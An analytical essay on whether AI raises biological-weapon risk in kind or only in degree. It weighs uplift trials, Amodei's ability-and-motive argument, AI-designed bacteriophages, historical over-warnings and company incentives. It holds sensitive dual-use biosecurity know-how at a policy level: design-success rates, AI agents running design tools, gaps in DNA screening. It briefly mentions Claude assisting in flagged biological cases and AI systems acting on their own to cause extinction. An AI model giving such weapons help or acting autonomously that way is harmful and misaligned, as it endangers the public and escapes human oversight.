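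This baseline is one of the trial's main benefits, according to a post by one of its authors for METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems. Experts used to disagree widely about how many beginners would succeed without AI. If a later trial found that AI raised the completion rate by 15 percentage points, officials could now tell that the rate had more than tripled. The author recommends a new trial about every six months to check the written tests that companies run on each model. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than one leading set of written biology tests, and the author thinks the shortage is in people who can run such trials, not in money.

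Trial results can also differ from what would happen outside the trial. Active Site's participants could not study at home, had only eight weeks and may have been slow to learn how to use AI well. A determined attacker might work for years with better tools. But an attacker would have to find materials and a place to work without attracting attention, and the trial supplied both. These conditions applied to both groups, so they distort the completion rates more than the comparison between the groups. The time limit may be an exception, if people need longer than eight weeks to learn how to get good advice from a model.

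The trial also doesn't show how much AI helps people who already have laboratory skills. Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Hindustan Times that people with advanced biology degrees might be more likely to benefit. They can ask precise questions and notice some wrong answers, and they already have the manual skills that a chatbot can't give them. METR's author expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

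Hindustan Times reported in May that Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026. If newer models give beginners the right advice and most still fail, the sceptics will have much stronger evidence than the first trial gave them. If many more succeed, the models' mistakes in 2025 hid how much beginners could do with good advice.

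## Does AI change the danger in kind, or are the earlier errors being repeated?

A future trial may find that newer models help beginners more than the 2025 models did. That would be a change of degree if AI further lowered a barrier that earlier technologies had already lowered, and a change in kind only if it removed one they had left in place.

People who think AI changes the danger in kind say that it can, or soon will be able to, explain why a user's experiment failed, run specialised software for someone who doesn't understand it, and design viruses that no scientist knows how to design. Neither the internet, which made published information easy to find, nor mail-order DNA, which let scientists build a virus without a natural sample, could do these things.

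A change in degree can be more dangerous than a change in kind. A tool that raised trained teams' chance of success from 5 to 20 percent would be a change in degree, but a government should probably worry about it more than about an entirely new ability that only three well-run laboratories could use.

### Amodei on ability and motive

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, Dario Amodei argues that killing on a huge scale takes both ability and motive, and that few people have both. He says someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a steady temperament and a career to lose, while someone who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill or the discipline. In his view, AI would give the would-be killer the expert's abilities. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more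 for its remedies than for its warnings.

In 2000, before today's AI chatbots, the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction "widely within reach of individuals or small groups". Amodei quotes Joy at length and calls him too pessimistic but prescient. Yet Amodei says that making a biological weapon still takes an enormous amount of expertise, so 25 years of progress in genetics have not given individuals the destructive power Joy predicted. Amodei is now making Joy's prediction about AI.

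The increase in danger would depend on how common the motive is among the people who gain the ability. Suppose 100,000 people can already make a dangerous virus and one in a million of them would use it. AI then gives the same ability to a million more.

| Motive among the newly able, compared with the experts | Expected attackers before | Expected attackers after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as common | 0.1 | 10.1 | 101-fold |
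| Equally common | 0.1 | 1.1 | 11-fold |
| A tenth as common | 0.1 | 0.2 | Twofold |

Amodei's argument belongs in the first row. Righetti's model for GovAI started from the last row, because he assumed that biologists were ten times as likely as other science graduates to attempt an attack. The two may be describing different things, since Righetti was estimating how many people try, while Amodei is guessing how many would try if they could. People seldom try what they think they can't do, and Righetti allowed for this only by doubling the rate for people newly able to carry out an attack.

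Two facts favour Amodei's view. School shootings, which take little skill, are far more common than attacks by trained biologists. Biological attacks also remain extremely rare even though the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, as Transformer points out.

The education of known terrorists seems to count against Amodei. Bergen and a colleague studied 79 jihadists responsible for five major attacks and found that more than half had been to university, mostly to study science or engineering. Amodei replies that if an attack is hard, the people who succeed will be able, even if most people who want to kill are not. His point is sound, because the sample comes entirely from successful attacks. For the same reason, the sample can't show how many less able people would have liked to do the same.

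Amodei is less careful about why skilled attackers have not used contagious diseases. He names Theodore Kaczynski (the mathematician known as the Unabomber), Bruce Ivins and Aum Shinrikyo, and says such weapons were beyond their abilities. This may be true of Aum, but he offers no evidence that Kaczynski or Ivins ever wanted to start an epidemic. He also calls Seiichi Endo the leader of Aum, although Endo ran only the biological programme.

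Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that people who could use AI for a biological attack may not want to. They might infect themselves, they could not choose their victims, and disease does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people. The work would also take months, longer than most disturbed people would persist. He calls this "very flimsy protection", because motives change and some terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, are very patient.

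But the hijackers belonged to an organisation, whereas the argument began with undisciplined loners. AI might supply the skill that such a loner lacks, but Amodei doesn't explain how it would supply the discipline. His remark that the motive "only has to materialize once" is true of any danger and doesn't help predict how soon that will happen. He says he would bet against attacks beginning as soon as they become feasible, and that the risk is serious over "a few years", but he gives no probability.

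He writes in a footnote that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shooting became more common later, apparently because murderers copied one another and not because of new technology. If he is right, forecasting looks even harder, because biological attacks could stay rare for decades after they become easier, or one notorious case could inspire several imitators.

Amodei's evidence so far concerns a change of degree. He writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. That resembles the gain in the company's planning trial, which scored written plans, not attacks. Even a true tripling would lower the barrier without removing it. His case for a difference in kind rests on a forecast of what a "genius in everyone's pocket" could do. An essay from the University of Virginia, *Dario Amodei's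 "The Adolescence of Technology"* (2026), also accepts the argument as one about what a "sufficiently capable" model could do.

### Help with the user's own problem

Amodei compares a chatbot to technical support. A patient adviser can talk someone who knows nothing about computers through a repair, and he fears that a model could similarly guide someone through making a weapon over weeks or months. A search engine can find written instructions, but it can't guide people through the work as the visiting designers did at the Soviet anthrax factory, so the lack of such help remained a barrier even with the internet.

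Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that there was a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between asking a question and hunting for the pieces of an answer. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a *New York Times* analysis of September 2026, reports that Tom Inglesby holds a similar view. He thinks a chatbot can offer a malicious user much more than a web search because the user can keep asking new questions until a problem is solved.

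Sceptics said in 2023 that everything a chatbot knew was already on Google. Amodei answers that this was never true, and that by the end of that year models were clearly going beyond Google on some steps. RAND's planning trial found no significant benefit, but this doesn't contradict him, because help with a few steps may not improve a whole plan. The sceptics' claim has since become harder to defend. CTC Sentinel reports that the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism questioned 27 models about weapons of mass destruction. It found that 15 gave information beyond what was publicly available, and that a third of the 27 gave what the researchers considered real assistance. The researchers did not test whether anyone could have used the answers.

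Before AI, people could get interactive help from a teacher, a colleague or strangers on an online forum, but any of them might wonder why someone was asking, refuse to answer or call the police. The greatest change for an attacker may be that he no longer has to involve anyone else. A company that monitors its chatbot can partly take the place of the suspicious colleague. Amodei says Anthropic's filters are meant to stop weeks of detailed advice more than the release of any single fact. The company has many chances to notice a conversation that long, but nobody can monitor it if the attacker runs a model on his own computer.

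Interactive help therefore meets the first half of the test, since earlier technologies did not provide it in a private and always available form. It has not met the second half, because beginners who had such help in Active Site's trial did no better on the core tasks than those without it.

### Agents that operate specialised tools

Biological design tools can do things that no chatbot can, but most people can't use them. The reporter for Transformer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's database and soon got lost in the results. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects this obstacle to disappear over the next few years. He thinks people will ask AI agents (models that operate other software to carry out tasks), which will run the specialised tools and explain the results in ordinary language. Claude did something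 close to this in the scorpion toxin test.

An AI agent of this kind would remove a real barrier to using new biological tools, but biological weapons can be made without those tools. The Soviet programme made its weapons without AlphaFold. AI agents would give an attacker an additional route without making the existing one easier, and both routes require laboratory work.

In War on the Rocks, Jason Kelber, who uses AI in bioengineering and studies how natural viruses move between species, rejects the idea that a rogue agent could order supplies and receive a finished virus with humans hardly aware of it. He thinks such a plan would stop at the laboratory, because a trained technician would have to handle the virus. He expects automated laboratories to become more common in the 2030s.

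*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, puts more weight on how quickly this is changing. Recent systems combine AI design with automated building and testing, and use each result to improve the next design, though the review's example concerns proteins, not viruses. If machines could reliably do all the laboratory work for anyone who asked, the sceptics' argument about hands-on skill would no longer apply, and the danger would be different in kind. Today's machines are far from able to do this, and companies that owned automated laboratories could still check their customers.

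### Designs beyond existing expertise

On 6 August 2026 *Science* published King, Driscoll and colleagues' *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*. The team, from Stanford and the Arc Institute, had used two biological design tools, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, which no one had reported doing before. According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), the researchers assembled 285 designs, and 16 (about 6 percent) produced working viruses.

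Only some of the 16 new viruses killed bacteria better than the natural virus they were modeled on, though *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first time* (Ozkan, 2026) gives the impression that all of them did. A mixture of the new viruses also worked against bacteria that had become resistant to the natural one, so the researchers hope to use such viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

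This is the clearest technical novelty in the four arguments. In 2003 Craig Venter's institute copied a virus of this general kind from a known sequence, whereas the Stanford team made viruses with sequences that nobody had found in nature or written down. King and colleagues also confirmed that one of these viruses works with a protein only distantly related to the usual one, so the tools did more than make trivial changes.

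The results are still a long way from a new human disease. The viruses can't infect people, and Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* explains that Evo 2's developers left viruses of humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Kelber adds that a design survived only if it was at least 92 percent identical to a known virus. He says the tools can produce something not exactly found in nature, "but not something unknown to mankind".

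The review mentioned above found no published study in which scientists showed that a new human pathogen designed by AI worked. This is only partly reassuring, because few responsible scientists would attempt the experiment and fewer would publish it. Still, success with a small virus that infects bacteria is poor evidence that AI could design one that causes human disease, because that virus would also have to survive the immune system and spread from person to person. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* says that designing new organisms easily is considerably beyond the most advanced AI, but may be closer than it seems.

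An earlier case shows how a list of designs can alarm people more than it should. In 2022 a small American drug company reversed the aim of its software, which then proposed thousands of toxic chemicals within hours. According to CTC Sentinel, the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin replied that nobody knew whether most of them could be made or would be stable. Drug companies use the same method and find few candidates worth producing out of millions. Unlike the drug company, the Stanford team built its designs and reported how many worked.

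Scientists disagreed about how worrying the viruses were. Kovac reported in *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried* that some thought the technology could be misused. Inglesby and his colleague Moritz Hanke, writing alongside the paper in *Science*, asked for a law requiring companies to screen DNA orders. New designs are harder to screen for, because a list of known dangerous sequences may not include them. But an attacker doesn't need a new disease, since natural ones can kill millions of people. For most would-be attackers, the difficulty of making a known virus therefore matters more than that of inventing one.

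### Lawson and the case for repetition

Sean Lawson, who has written a book on exaggerated warnings about cyberattacks, thinks the current warnings about AI resemble ones he has heard before. In the summer of 1999, as an intern at a research centre in Monterey, California, he wrote most of the entries on Aum Shinrikyo for a database of chemical and biological incidents. In *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, published on the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks, Lawson (2026) complains that officials were using the occasion to warn about AI. A report by the House Intelligence Committee quoted testimony that AI presents a challenge similar to the "failure of imagination" before the attacks. In *The New York Times*, Philip Bobbitt, who had worked on Clinton's National Security Council, predicted two kinds of attack: an AI-designed cyberattack on essential services, and an AI-designed disease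 released by a small group or an individual.

Lawson points out that before September 11, national security officials were imagining cyberattacks and bioterrorism, but the attackers instead used hijacked airliners. He thinks the officials suffered from "over active imaginations", worrying about so many new technologies that they didn't know where to look.

He is right that people had plenty of imagination in the 1990s, and Bobbitt's list closely resembles the older one. His claim that these fears helped officials miss the attack is harder to establish. Bergen instead blames senior officials' preoccupation with hostile states such as Iraq. The CIA repeatedly and secretly warned the Bush administration about al-Qaeda in the spring and summer of 2001, but these officials did not believe that a terrorist group could be so dangerous. The two explanations overlap, since officials feared Iraq partly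 because of its supposed weapons, but Bergen's depends less on technology.

A repeated warning doesn't have to be wrong every time. In 1991 the writer Winn Schwartau began warning of an "electronic Pearl Harbor", and Lawson calls the following decade of cyberattacks lacklustre. Amodei notes that AI-led cyberattacks have now happened on a large scale, including for espionage. These attacks have not killed thousands of people, so they don't vindicate Schwartau, but anyone who dismissed the whole subject in 2001 because the first predictions had failed would also have been wrong. Lawson's history is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it can't replace examining what the new technology does.

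The stronger argument that earlier errors are being repeated comes from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history of "de-skilling" predictions, which are claims that a new technology will reduce the skill needed to make biological weapons. On this reading, AI is the latest technology to prompt such claims, and the people making them have again mistaken help with one part of the work for mastery of all of it.

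Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy supports this view in part. According to Enikos, he told *The New York Times* that chatbots such as Claude have so far had a relatively limited net effect on biological risk. He thinks this could change with models trained directly on biological data. His position is compatible with Inglesby's, because a chatbot may be far better than a search engine and still add little to the danger if attackers were held back by something other than a lack of information.

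Sceptics should be careful about relying on older assessments. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the available research did not suggest an immediate risk from either language models or biological tools. That was a fair reading in December 2024, but models have since outscored virologists on practical questions, and the AI-designed viruses have appeared. Amodei says sceptics retreated from claiming that models offered nothing new to claiming that they could not help with every stage of an attack. He is partly right, and the older claim deserved to be abandoned. But the newer one is a reasonable objection, since an attack requires every stage to work.

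### Kelber's middle position

Kelber thinks AI already lets moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in ways that once required more skill. He also thinks that it can't invent a virus from nothing, and that nobody can make one without essential supplies. He argues that people who fear AI will invent a virus that ends civilisation encourage reckless remedies, while biologists who say AI adds nothing leave the world unprepared.

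His evidence is the rising share of designs that work. In 2022, the best methods for designing proteins that attach to a chosen target succeeded about once in a thousand attempts. By 2025, about half of the designs worked. If designs succeed or fail independently, a team would have had to test about 3,000 designs in 2022 for a 95 percent chance of at least one success, but only five in 2025. Testing 3,000 designs needs a large organisation, while a few people could test five, so this change of degree is large enough to alter who can take part.

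Kelber gives a medical example of what such a team might do. A small biotechnology company used AI to adapt a harmless virus to carry treatments to a hard-to-reach part of the body. The work took months, and manufacturing and animal testing probably cost the most. He says that states, companies and some university laboratories could afford work on this scale, and that the team needed will keep getting smaller. But success with proteins doesn't guarantee similar progress with whole viruses, whose parts have to work together, and fewer than one in ten of the Stanford designs worked.

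His history supports both sides of the argument about hands-on skill. Almost 20 years ago, as a 19-year-old intern, he produced live poliovirus from DNA mailed to his laboratory. He says the process has hardly changed, so AI has not eliminated the manual work. His experience also shows that a teenager could do it, although he worked in an established laboratory with everything he needed. Tens of thousands of workers now have the necessary skills.

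If Kelber is right, the people to worry about already have some training and work in groups, unlike Amodei's disturbed loner. Most of the specialists who spoke to Transformer were also more concerned about sophisticated attackers than about novices. On Amodei's own account of motive, such people have careers to lose and seldom want to kill strangers, unless a government or a movement asks them to. AI would then increase the danger more by helping the few groups already inclined to attack succeed than by suddenly creating many new attackers.

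Kelber doubts that slowing the development of the most advanced chatbots or strengthening their filters would do as much against biological attacks as against cyberattacks, because the important design tools are separate, specialised and much cheaper to build. He would put more effort into checking orders for synthetic DNA and preparing for epidemics of known viruses.

### Who is warning

Bergen writes that the AI danger "feels like a dystopian reality" because industry leaders, not politicians, are raising the alarm. But people outside politics also raised the earlier alarms, and the warnings Lawson collected in 2026 came from a congressional committee and former officials. Inglesby has taken part in both periods, as a designer of Dark Winter and now as a critic of AI safeguards.

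A better version of Bergen's argument is that AI companies have evidence no outsider has. They can test models without their safeguards, see results before anyone else and watch what users ask for. Anthropic has such evidence when it says that a new model helps trained scientists. Ken Alibek could speak with similar authority about the Soviet programme, but not about how easily terrorists could copy it.

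AI companies also have an interest in issuing these warnings. In *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (Portside, 2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asks whether the warnings are a ploy to make AI look powerful before companies sell shares to the public, or a distraction from complaints about their wealth and use of resources. She doesn't know, but suspects the truth is somewhere in between. A warning that a product could help end civilisation implies that the product is very capable, and a company that warns early looks responsible if something goes wrong.

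Some of the evidence points the other way. Amodei says that Anthropic's filters account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models, which reduces its profits. The California and New York laws that the company supported exempt firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so they would be a poor way to suppress small competitors. A company that believed the danger was imaginary would have little reason to pay for safeguards unless customers and governments valued a reputation for safety. The spending therefore shows that Anthropic takes the subject seriously, but not how large the danger is.

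Employees have different interests from chief executives. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The Day AI Creates Bioweapons") reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic in September 2026, accused both it and his former employer OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. Their criticism of their own industry is hard to explain as advertising. But they were talking about human extinction by any route, including AI systems acting on their own, and did not estimate the risk of bioterrorism. Jetelina's article gives a similar figure with a date of 2030, which seems to combine Hubinger's probability with Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone this decade.

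Companies have reasons to play down the danger too. Strict filters annoy paying scientists, and admitting that a product is dangerous may delay its release. These mixed incentives make it easy for a company to warn loudly about AI in general while reassuring people about its own products. Anthropic's disclosure of its five biological cases was more useful than a general warning because it covered the company's own product and included help that Claude had given. The subtitle of Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, omits that help, saying that the company blocked "five concerning chats", although Claude had drafted a complete grant application in one of the cases.

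A company's tests of its own model deserve more weight than its forecasts about terrorists, especially if the British AI Security Institute or another outsider can repeat the tests. Outside checks matter a great deal in biology because much of the evidence is too sensitive to publish, so readers often have only the company's word.

### The two periods side by side

The table compares the reasoning of the two periods. "Same inference" means that people still draw the same kind of conclusion from the same kind of evidence.

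| Pattern | Earlier alarms | AI-bio warnings | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the threat by what an attack could do | Modelled attacks on cities, counts of hospital beds | Tests of what models can explain | Same inference, with a little new evidence from users' requests |
| Joining ability to motive | Joy's "extreme individuals" | Amodei's disturbed loner | Same inference, about a new technology |
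| Learning from Aum Shinrikyo | The cult proved that terrorists would try | AI could fill the gaps that defeated the cult | New argument, not yet tested |
| Acting on the worst case | A 1 percent chance treated as a certainty | Safeguards because a company "could no longer" rule out harm | Better evidence about ability, still little about probability |
| Citing scripted crises | Dark Winter | The AI-enabled pandemic rehearsed in Munich | Same inference |
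| Extending a technology's trend | Spread of the internet, falling DNA prices | Rising scores on biology tests | Better evidence, because the tests measure knowledge that attackers lacked |
| Explaining the lack of attacks | Attacks were a matter of "when" | The record comes from before AI | New argument, which only time or failed plots can test |
| Expecting expertise to matter less | Published recipes and simpler tools | Interactive advice and agents | New argument, but no clear gain for beginners yet |
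| Designing new diseases | Fiction and speculation | Working viruses that infect only bacteria | Better evidence, none of it from human diseases |
| Trusting people with inside knowledge | Weapons scientists and a defector | Company leaders and researchers | Same inference, with a stronger commercial interest |

Some of these verdicts are open to dispute. A sceptic could say that a test score is no closer to an attack than a DNA price. But the scores measure expert advice, and the most serious known attempt went wrong for lack of expertise. Aum could afford DNA but had nobody who understood bacteria. Someone alarmed by AI could object to "same inference" in the row on motive, because Joy was writing about tools that still needed skilled users and Amodei is writing about a tool that may supply the skill. That difference concerns ability, though, and neither man had evidence of how many people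 would use such a tool to start an epidemic.
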